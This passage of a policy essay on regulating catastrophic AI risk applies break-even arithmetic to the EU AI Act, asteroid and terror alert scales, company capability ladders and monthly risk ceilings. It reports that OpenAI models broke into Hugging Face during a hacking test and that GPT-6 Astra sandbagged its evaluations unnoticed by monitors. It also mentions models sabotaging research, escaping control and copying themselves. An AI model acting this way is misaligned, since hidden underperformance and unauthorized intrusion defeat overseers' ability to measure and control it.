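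Under the Act, the Commission can also restrict or recall a general-purpose model. A recall costs far more than testing, so a court should expect evidence about the particular model, not just the number of operations used to train it.

### The changes of 2026

The EU amended the Act before most of the high-risk duties took effect. The amending regulation was in force by 29 July 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). It postpones the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but doesn't change their content (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). High-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028 (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). The regulation also bans certain sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CADE, *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, 2026).

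Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes mostly postponed them. The break-even rule supports the second point. Suppose a requirement costs €10 billion a year and prevents €8 billion of harm. Postponing it by 16 months avoids a net loss of about €2.7 billion, but the requirement is just as disproportionate when it takes effect. Delay improves a requirement only if compliance becomes cheaper or more effective during the delay, for example because technical standards are ready.

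The amendments make little difference to the risk of catastrophe. They don't change the core duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, according to Your AI Reference (2026). The EU's AI Office gained its full enforcement powers over these models in August 2026, the date set in the original Act.

### The cheapest measure and the worthwhile measure

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges governments to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about its probability. They base this on the precautionary principle and the human right to life. They read the phrase "cost-effective measures" in the Rio Declaration as requiring governments to choose the cheapest way of achieving a goal, but not to show that the goal is worth the cost.

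The difference can be large. Suppose a government wants to remove 10% of the danger and can do it for either $1 trillion or $600 billion. The $600 billion option is more cost-effective at any probability of catastrophe, but under the break-even rule it is worthwhile only if that probability is at least about 0.18%. At the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.05%, the government would spend $600 billion to remove $170 billion of expected loss.

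Cost-effectiveness is therefore useful only after someone has decided how much danger to remove. Druzin and colleagues say that progress in science or defence could never justify AI development if the consequence were human extinction. That is true if extinction is certain, but the decision is about a chance of extinction. They would also keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible harms, including any threat of extinction. This could amount to an indefinite halt, which in the earlier illustration required a probability of catastrophe of about 3% to justify it.

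The legal scholar John McGinnis takes the opposite position. According to Druzin and colleagues, he sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now and thinks regulators should wait until they know more, because the benefits of AI are certain while experts disagree about the danger.

This is a reasonable argument against expensive restrictions, but not against measures cheap enough to be worthwhile even if catastrophe is unlikely. Some of the knowledge that was missing when McGinnis wrote in 2022 has since arrived, such as evidence of the models' hacking abilities. Waiting for the rest is risky if the decisive evidence could be the catastrophe itself. In *Pfizer*, the Court held that the Council did not have to wait for the first infected patient before acting.

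### Sunstein's objection and Steel's two conditions

The law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle "threatens to be paralyzing", because regulation and inaction can both be dangerous and the principle forbids both. Applied to AI, the principle would rule out development, because AI might kill everyone, and also a pause, because a pause might let a less careful country develop AI first.

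Sunstein still accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. According to Druzin and colleagues, this "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" allows a large margin of safety, as long as regulators choose the least costly means. The principle gives less guidance when the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe.

The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes a solution in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a proportionate precaution must be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the principle that supports it doesn't also advise against it, and efficient if no less costly consistent precaution would be enough. Suppose the principle is to restrict anything that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe. A pause in AI development by one country may then be inconsistent, because it could plausibly lead to a catastrophe by helping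 a reckless rival. A treaty that also binds the rival avoids that particular problem.

In the break-even formula, consistency concerns the backfire risk (b) and efficiency concerns the cost (C). But consistency is a yes-or-no test, so it doesn't measure how large b is. In the earlier licensing example, a 30-day review with a backfire risk of one in 10,000 was worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe was above 0.35%. If the backfire was plausible, a strict consistency test would reject the review however likely the catastrophe was. Requiring stronger evidence before a danger counts would let the review pass, but the AI catastrophe it is meant to prevent might then not count either.

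### Evidence, deference and deaths on both sides

Proportionality adds a minimum standard of evidence, which the break-even rule lacks. Suppose a six-month recall of a model costs $5 billion and halves the chance that the model causes the reference loss. The break-even rule then requires a probability of only about three in a million. Anyone could invent a scenario with that probability that nobody could refute. Under *Pfizer*, a government would need scientific grounds for its concern, which protects developers from recalls based on guesses about enormous losses.

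The test also requires governments to consider milder options and who bears the burden. The break-even rule adds up costs across society, so a $5 billion loss counts the same whether it ruins one company or costs every resident $15. But a court can ask whether the company had time to adjust, as Pfizer's customers had.

Once there is credible evidence, though, the courts leave most of the decision to governments. In *Pfizer*, the court could have invalidated the ban only for a manifest error in weighing its costs and benefits. Under this standard, courts might uphold both a restriction that requires a 0.3% probability of catastrophe to justify it and one that requires 8%, although the median AI expert's estimate of 0.4% per decade would justify only the first.

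The priority for health doesn't settle cases about the most burdensome measures either. In 1999 the Court's president refused to suspend the ban while Pfizer's case was pending, ruling that economic interests can't outweigh public health, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999). That rule is enough when the other side would lose only profits. But if delaying superintelligence would also delay cures, there are deaths on both sides, and judges could compare them only by estimating the probability of catastrophe.

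## The Torino asteroid scale and threat levels for AI

Governments could avoid arguing over each AI restriction separately by agreeing in advance on a scale of threat levels, with a stronger response at each higher level. Cheap measures would begin when the danger was small, and expensive ones only when it was larger. Astronomers have used such a scale for asteroids, the Torino scale, since 1999, and AI companies have since built their own for dangerous capabilities.

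### How the Torino scale works

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at MIT, designed the Torino scale. It gives each possible collision in the next 100 years a whole number from 0 to 10, based on the probability of impact and the energy the object would release, in megatons of TNT. The table condenses NASA's published descriptions.

| Level | Colour | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Almost no chance of a collision, or too small to matter | None |
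| 1 | Green | A routine discovery, with a collision extremely unlikely | More observations, no public concern |
| 2–4 | Yellow | A close pass, with at least a 1% chance of local (3) or regional (4) destruction | Attention from astronomers, and at levels 3 and 4 from officials and the public if the date is less than ten years away |
| 5–7 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of regional or global disaster | Urgent observation and possibly government planning, which is international at level 7 |
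| 8–10 | Red | A certain collision, with local, regional or global damage | None stated |

For collisions with a probability below 1%, each boundary between levels is a line on which p × E^(2/3) is constant, where p is the probability and E is the energy. A 100-megaton object leaves level 1 when its probability reaches 1%, and a 100,000-megaton object leaves it at 0.01%. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so objects on the same boundary have about the same expected area of destruction. The break-even rule similarly treats a small chance of a huge loss like a larger chance of a smaller one.

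Any object with an impact energy under one megaton is at level 0, even if it is certain to hit. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 injured about 1,500 people and would have been at level 0.

The Torino level is mainly for informing the public. Two international groups, set up on the advice of a UN committee, use simpler thresholds to decide when to act. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a formal warning when an object more than 10 metres wide has at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth. If the object is also more than 50 metres wide and could hit within 50 years, the second group, made up of space agencies, starts planning missions to deflect it.

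### Apophis and 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid Apophis in June 2004, lost it, and found it again that December. On 23 December NASA gave it about a 1 in 300 chance of hitting Earth on 13 April 2029, which put it at level 2 on the Torino scale. A day later the chance was 1.6% and the level was 4, the highest any object has reached. By 27 December the chance was 2.7%. Then astronomers found Apophis in images from the previous March, and the longer record of its path ruled out a collision in 2029. Radar measurements in 2021 ruled one out for at least a century.

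A telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city, and for a while astronomers thought it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

| Date in 2025 | Probability of impact | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | just over 1% | 3 |
| Early February | 2.3% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 3 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1 |
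| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 |

Estimates often rise like this before they collapse. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 1.27 million kilometres long, and is equally likely to cross at any point. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it covers 1% of the line. New observations then shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the chance of a collision rises to about 3.2%, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. If the next observations leave Earth off the line, the chance falls to zero. Out of 100 such asteroids, the estimate would reach 3.2% for about 31, and one of those would hit. In Science News Explores' *Killers from Outer Space*, Binzel compares this with watching a baseball come off the bat that at first seems to be heading for you but usually turns out to be a foul ball.

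The public didn't always understand this. According to Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*, Binzel said that early warnings of very unlikely impacts had frightened people, the opposite of what he intended. In 2005 astronomers renamed level 1 from "events meriting careful monitoring" to "normal" and added that new observations would very likely return a level 1 object to level 0.

Even the 1% estimate for 2024 YR4 could have justified an expensive response. Suppose an impact would cause $1 trillion of damage, and a $1 billion spacecraft would have an even chance of preventing it. The spacecraft would then be worth building if the probability of impact were above 0.2%. It was still better to wait, because a few weeks of telescope time cost very little and would probably show whether the asteroid would hit. But the asteroid was about to fade from view until 2028. If the chance of impact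 had still been 3% when it faded, space agencies would have had to decide whether to start building a spacecraft without knowing more.

### The colour-coded terrorism alerts

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of terrorism, from green (low) to red (severe). Officials chose the colour by judging how credible, specific and imminent a threat was and how much harm it could do. They did not define a probability or event that would trigger a change of colour.

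The country started at yellow, the middle level. Officials raised it to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003, and lowered it to yellow each time. They never used green or blue. They used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. Air travel then stayed at orange for almost five years, until the government scrapped the system in 2011, and by then an orange alert gave passengers no new information.

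Federal agencies had their own lists of precautions for each colour, but other people got little guidance. During the alert of February 2003, officials suggested buying duct tape and plastic sheeting to seal a room against a chemical attack.

In March 2003 American mayors estimated that the orange terror alert and the start of the Iraq war were together costing cities about $70 million a week, or $280 million over four weeks. At $10 million per death, an attack that killed 3,000 people would be a $30 billion loss. If the extra policing cut the chance of such an attack by a tenth, that chance had to be at least about 9% over the four weeks to justify the spending. Officials never gave a probability, so people outside government couldn't tell whether the alert was worth the money.

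Vague criteria also made the threat level easier to use for politics. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, wrote in a 2009 memoir that cabinet colleagues had urged raising it just before the 2004 presidential election. Ridge wondered whether their reason was security or politics. The level did not change.

The replacement system dropped the colours. Each alert describes a particular threat, recommends what to do about it, and expires on a stated date unless officials extend it.

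### Capability levels at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published a scale for AI in September 2023, based on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Each AI Safety Level requires stronger protection against theft and misuse than the one below. In May 2025 the company applied level 3 protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if its safeguards couldn't keep up with a model's abilities. Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

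OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. The definitions below come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). That framework was still in force when GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach Critical, came out in September 2026.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice make a known weapon | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological threat without human help |
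| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
| AI research | Helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career assistant would | Fully automates AI research |

At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model against theft, and for biology and hacking it must also have safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical level, it needs safeguards while it is still developing the model, and must halt development until it has specified them. The framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A loss of $340 billion would meet that definition, and is one ten-thousandth of the reference loss.

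### What the Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra triggered

In the summer of 2026, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. Without waiting for certainty, it paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could act on its own.

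OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some of the extra computing and delays that its safety measures involved. Monitoring a model added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert from the monitoring is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned training run and stopped some training for two weeks. The two-week stop was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, so the Critical rating explains only part of the slowdown.

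The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the new safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning, but reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Internally, it encrypted saved copies of the model and required new versions to pass behavioural tests before staff could use them.

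The evidence for the rating was mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra worked for 29 hours to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser. That copy of the browser lacked some protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. In tests by Irregular, an outside company, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems but gives no number, so a less cautious company could have rated the same model High.

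When the framework came out in 2025, it also did not yet specify its strongest response, the safeguards for Critical models, as the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. OpenAI was still defining some of them in August 2026, while continuing the Astra training that already met the new rules. A company that has to invent its safeguards after a model reaches the threshold has a strong commercial reason to settle for ones it can build quickly.

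### Capability without probability

A Critical rating describes what a model can do with the right tools and access, but not how likely a catastrophe is. An asteroid scale with the same defect would grade objects by their impact energy and ignore their chance of hitting Earth.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that criminals try to use a model for a major attack, a 10% chance that they get past its safeguards, and a 20% chance that the attack then succeeds. The chance of disaster is then 1%. If better safeguards cut the chance of getting past them from 10% to 1%, the chance of disaster falls to 0.1%, but the model's rating doesn't change because the model is just as capable as before.

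This makes it hard to tell whether a response is worth its cost. If Astra brings $50 billion a year more in benefits than older models, a 27-day delay costs $3.7 billion. If the added safeguards halve the chance of an attack that would cause $300 billion of damage, the attack must have a probability of at least about 2.5% without them to justify the delay. The rating doesn't show whether the true probability is that high.

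Critical is also the highest level in OpenAI's framework. A later model could be far better at hacking than Astra and still be rated Critical, so the ratings could become as uninformative as the permanent orange alert at airports. OpenAI has recognised that it needs more than the present levels. It was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of the kind OpenAI had paused could continue.

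### Adding probabilities to capability levels

Other dangerous industries set limits on risk itself. In American aviation, a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give these examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and propose similar limits for AI.

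They don't want companies to rely on such limits directly, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. Instead, a regulator or company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. Experts would then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. In daily decisions the company would mostly watch for those capabilities, which are easier to test.

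Suppose the limit is a 0.1% chance per year that a model causes a severe cyberattack, and experts estimate that without safeguards the chance is 0.05% for a model rated High and 1% for one rated Critical. The High model is already within the limit, but the Critical model needs safeguards that cut the risk by at least 90%. If experts later find that the Critical model is less dangerous than they thought, they can relax the safeguards without changing the limit.

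Koessler and colleagues argue that this would make it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable only after learning what it would cost to reduce it. It could also direct safety budgets to where they reduce risk most. But a limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates, and choosing the limit requires difficult value judgements, such as how much weight to give AI's benefits and the cost of safety measures. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform decisions but not to settle them automatically.

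The break-even rule suggests that each response should begin at the probability of catastrophe that justifies its cost. In the earlier illustrations, this was 0.03% per decade for a $10 billion research programme and 0.3% for a six-month pause. A single limit for both would either start the research too late or the pause too early. Some proposals go further and cap the risk a company may cause each month.

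### Who sets the thresholds

At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. The company writes the definitions, runs most of the tests and decides whether its own product passes. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that democratic institutions should make such decisions. They say AI companies and some safety organisations are using the race with China and speculation about extinction to justify lower safety standards than those for nuclear power.

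Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should measure risks and let others decide which are acceptable. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. Applied to extinction, that would allow a probability of about 0.1% per decade. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.05% is half that limit, and the median AI expert's estimate of 0.4% is four times the limit. A limit for extinction should probably be stricter than Starr's, which doesn't depend on whether people die separately or all at once.

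Khlaaf and West are mainly concerned with military AI, but their worry about companies setting their own limits also applies to the capability ladders. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. OpenAI made its rules stricter in August 2026, but it could reverse those changes just as easily. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

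### When to declare an emergency

Capability levels guide what a company does before it releases a model, but they are less useful once a model has escaped its developers' control. In a RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement among experts on the best warning signs. They recommend that developers write and practise escalation plans, because containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

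OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which came a year later, has a clear trigger, with a defined event, a deadline, and an action that follows unless staff can show that the alarm is false. But it covers only the company's own systems. New York's reporting law will give companies 72 hours to report most incidents, which is too slow for officials to help contain a model that is copying itself to other computers.

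### What an AI ladder would need

In 2018 Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger published a colour-coded scale, inspired by the Torino scale, for global catastrophes, including those from AI. OpenAI's ladder doesn't use it. A scale that governments could act on would need published estimates of probability as well as capability, preferably from people who don't profit when the estimates are low. Each level would also need a response that officials had already agreed on and funded, and a rule for returning to a lower level.

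The rule for lowering the threat level is harder to write for AI than for asteroids, because the danger from AI depends on how people respond to it, while announcing a higher level doesn't change an asteroid's orbit. Suppose restrictions cut the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 0.5%. If officials lifted them because 0.5% is below a 1% trigger, the probability would return to 2%. As in the break-even rule, officials should compare the trigger with the probability without the restrictions.

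More observation may not settle how dangerous an AI model is. Astronomers know the physics of orbits, so each night of data brings them closer to knowing whether an asteroid will hit Earth. Tests can improve knowledge of what an AI model can do, but they reveal much less about who will misuse it or how well society will respond. A model can also behave differently during tests. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests of its abilities, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. A low score could therefore mean that a model is harmless or that it is hiding what it can do.

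Officials had almost eight years before the asteroid 2024 YR4 might hit Earth, and they could expect a clearer estimate of the risk within weeks. That is why the Torino scale can reserve government planning for its higher levels, even though a deflection mission might be worthwhile at a much lower probability of impact. A scale for AI threats that required the same degree of certainty could trigger expensive responses too late.

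## Monthly risk limits and other restrictions that tighten with risk

A year's delay to AI development costs about the same whether the danger is large or small. A limit on risk costs very little when the danger is small, because companies already below the limit can carry on as before. Such a limit can therefore be worthwhile at a lower probability of catastrophe than a fixed delay, as long as someone can tell when the danger is high.

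Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that AI development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and that otherwise it is safe. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.075%. A year's delay that costs $3 trillion and lowers the 75% to 40% removes about $1.2 trillion of expected loss, so it isn't worth its cost. A rule that imposes the same delay only if development proves dangerous removes the same expected loss, but its expected cost is only about $3 billion plus the cost of finding out whether development is dangerous.

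False alarms weaken this advantage. Even with assessors who always detected the danger, the rule would stop being worthwhile if they raised the alarm in about 40% of safe cases. If they detected the danger half the time, a false alarm rate of about 20% would be enough to make the rule not worthwhile.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four rules that the US government could impose on American companies. The project would start with the simplest rule and choose only one of the middle two.

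| Rule | Example | What auditors check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That no computing power improves models | Companies can prepare training data for later |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How companies use their chips | Most of the extra time comes early, when the danger is lower |
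| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models help with research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | About 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself | The estimates are subjective |

The minimum shares leave 5% of computing power for making models more capable. A company could try to exceed that limit by labelling capability research as safety research, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference. Having to publish the research reduces the temptation, because the company would be paying for work that its competitors could also use. But a company that has to publish everything may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, making them less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise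 the share once the system worked.

The nine-month rule becomes more restrictive as risk rises, and nobody has to estimate the risk. If AI improves slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one, so the rule barely slows research. If AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, the older model is much weaker, and the rule slows research a lot. People who doubt that this speed-up will happen should therefore expect the rule to be a fairly small burden. The rule also gives the newest models less opportunity to sabotage research or pass their own goals on to their successors.

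The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk ceiling would be best, because it rewards anything that reduces risk. A company could stay below the ceiling by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved, choosing a safer but less efficient design, or monitoring its models more closely. Under minimum shares, the company would get no credit for these steps.

### The arithmetic behind 1% a month

The proposed ceiling comes from the example that Gan's models also use. In that example, there are three leading companies, the dangerous period lasts 18 months, and the regime lowers the chance that AI irreversibly takes control from 75% to about 40%.

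The proposal doesn't show how these figures lead to 1%, but we can rebuild the calculation using monthly hazards. A hazard is the chance of catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard H gives a probability of

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. A probability of 40% corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51. Dividing this by three companies and 18 months gives 0.95% per company per month, or roughly 1%. By the same calculation, the 75% probability at full speed corresponds to about 2.6% per company per month.

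This calculation assumes that the dangerous period still lasts 18 months. If the regime adds a year of delay, three companies that stay at the 1% ceiling for all 30 months cause a total risk of 59%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly ceiling of 0.57%. A monthly limit lets a slower company use its allowance for more months, so limiting the total hazard would control the probability of catastrophe more directly.

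The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its ceiling of one per cent a month is enormous compared with aviation's one in a billion per flight hour. The ceiling is about 14 in a million per hour, or 14,000 times the aviation limit. The loss from a catastrophe would also be far greater than the loss from a plane crash. With the reference loss of $3.4 quadrillion, one company at the ceiling causes an expected loss of $34 trillion a month, more than the United States produces in a year.

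The break-even rule would often justify a stricter limit. In the earlier illustrations, making users wait a month longer for new models costs $250 billion over ten years. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.007 percentage points. If superintelligence would have saved everyone who died during the month, the threshold rises to about 0.07 percentage points.

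The 1% limit instead reflects what the United States might achieve alone without losing its lead. The AI Futures Project would tighten it if China adopted similar rules and loosen it if China sped up. Even 1% could be hard to meet, because companies would need plans for events such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than expected.

### Keeping both a ceiling and a deadline

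A government that limits risk while racing a rival promises to hold the monthly hazard below the ceiling and to prevent AI development from falling too far behind schedule. In Gan's model of risk ceilings, the government can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough.

The model uses the AI Futures Project's example and allows a delay of at most 12 months, roughly the time China would need to catch up if American development stopped. The monthly hazard is

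λ = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state risk from the current model and k is the step risk per unit of new capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the hazard halves each time S rises by 0.69. Under Gan's central assumptions, a month of research with the usual 5% of computing power reduces all later hazard by 8.3%.

Gan sets the ceiling at about 1.6% per company per month. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model alone would be 57 times the ceiling for all three companies combined. Researchers would have to halve that risk about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of at least 17.2 months.

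The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the 17.2 months become 34.4, and no rule can meet both requirements. Meeting both takes at least 57% of the central value for productivity (17.2 divided by 30). The true minimum is higher, because this calculation leaves no computing power for developing the AI.

Gan then constructs a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the central value. The company uses all its computing power for safety research in the first year, then follows its original development path a year late. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, the capability research that used to take half of it takes only an eighth, and the rest goes to safety research. Between 57% and 69%, Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work.

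At the 69% level, this policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the central full-speed case. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. That includes everything they would have received in the first two years, because they get no service until the AI is finished in month 30. If safety research is as productive as in Gan's central assumption, the risk falls to 2%.

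Stronger evidence about productivity would greatly reduce the loss from the ceiling. If the government could rule out productivity below the central value, the company could learn for only 7.5 months and keep serving customers after that. The loss would be 4.1% of five-year value, and the risk would again be about 8%.

Going from 75% to 8% is an efficacy of 89%. If five years of AI services were worth $5 trillion, losing 13% of them would cost $650 billion, and the required probability of catastrophe would be about 0.02%. Counting the people superintelligence would have saved during the year's delay raises the required probability to about 0.9%. Both results depend on Gan's estimate of research productivity.

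### What a year's pause is used for

Gan also examines simpler policies that pause development for 12 months. The remaining risk depends mostly on how the company uses its computing power during the pause.

| Pause of 12 months | Risk left | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Starts immediately; research computing goes to safety; development then follows its original path | 15% | 80% |
| Starts after 1.5 months; research computing goes to safety; development then resumes with its full share | 20% | 73% |
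| Starts immediately; safety research keeps its usual 5%; total computing power stands still | 40% | 47% |
| Starts immediately; safety research teaches nothing; total computing power keeps growing | 70% | 6% |

The 40% is the AI Futures Project's figure for its whole regime. If we count ordinary deaths, moving the research computing to safety work lowers the required probability of catastrophe from the earlier 1.7% to about 1.0%.

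The small gain in the last row comes from the chips the company acquires while it waits, not from safety research. The extra chips later let it move past the dangerous intermediate models faster, although this speed could itself add danger.

Under Gan's central assumptions, pausing immediately is best because about three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, and knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of it. Bostrom's case for pausing late relies on safety research becoming more productive once researchers have a more advanced system to study. In Gan's model, tripling that productivity by the end isn't enough to make waiting better. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as models change, the best time to start is after about nine months, and the pause then leaves a 27% risk instead of 30%.

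Pausing too late is much worse than pausing too early. After about month 17, even a pause that moves research computing into safety raises the total risk, because the company is already operating a very dangerous model and has little development left to make safer.

An immediate pause that lowers the total risk to 15% would still leave the monthly risk above Gan's ceiling near the end. With only the usual safety research afterwards, the pause would have to last 17.2 months to keep the monthly risk within the ceiling. (By coincidence, this equals the minimum research time above.) A government that cares about total risk might therefore accept a pause that a monthly ceiling would rule out.

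### Limiting speed instead of risk

A ceiling on monthly risk makes the risk more predictable than minimum shares of computing power do, but it leaves the length of the delay uncertain. In Gan's simulations, the ceiling that uses up the 12 months under the central estimate of how productive safety research is would take 25 months if the research is half as productive, and 52 if it is a quarter as productive. China could overtake the United States long before a delay of that length ended.

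Slowing down can also increase the risk if safety research achieves nothing, because companies spend longer operating dangerous models. In that case, Gan finds that minimum shares raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring older models for research raises it by 16.8 points, although Gan uses a lag of 21 months instead of nine so that the rule causes a full year's delay.

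A regulator using Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and sets the cap there. A company can stay below the cap, and might if it has private evidence of danger. Because scaling up is irreversible, that caution also benefits society.

The regulator therefore doesn't need to know everything the company knows, and has no reason to add taxes or bonuses below the cap. The same approach works if the extra time lets people develop protections as well as learn.

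But the model has only one company, which loses when the technology harms society. A company in a race may lose more by falling behind than from such harm. The cap also depends on the regulator's view of the danger, so companies still have a reason to influence that view.

### Amodei's two essays

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for companies to slow the improvement of their models without stopping it. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and could soon advance faster than people's ability to control it. The other was that OpenAI's models had just attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a similar group of more capable models could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

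Even certain damage of $300 billion wouldn't justify a delay that costs $3 trillion. Amodei's case for slowing down therefore depends on the much larger losses he expects if models keep improving without better safeguards. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are far more useful to safety researchers than those of 2023.

The September essay proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, that democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed, and that the United States seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first proposal immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators.

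*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants states to still be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the rules.

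### OpenAI's limits and the problem with perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as a way to keep people in charge as AI improves. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be.

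OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the actual next word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for comparing companies this way and published OpenAI's figures (Pachocki, 2026).

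A fixed limit could quickly become outdated. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would have taken four and a half years to reach a limit 0.1 below the current level at the old rate, but would take less than eight months at the new one. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own code, so another company would need the same test material for a fair comparison.

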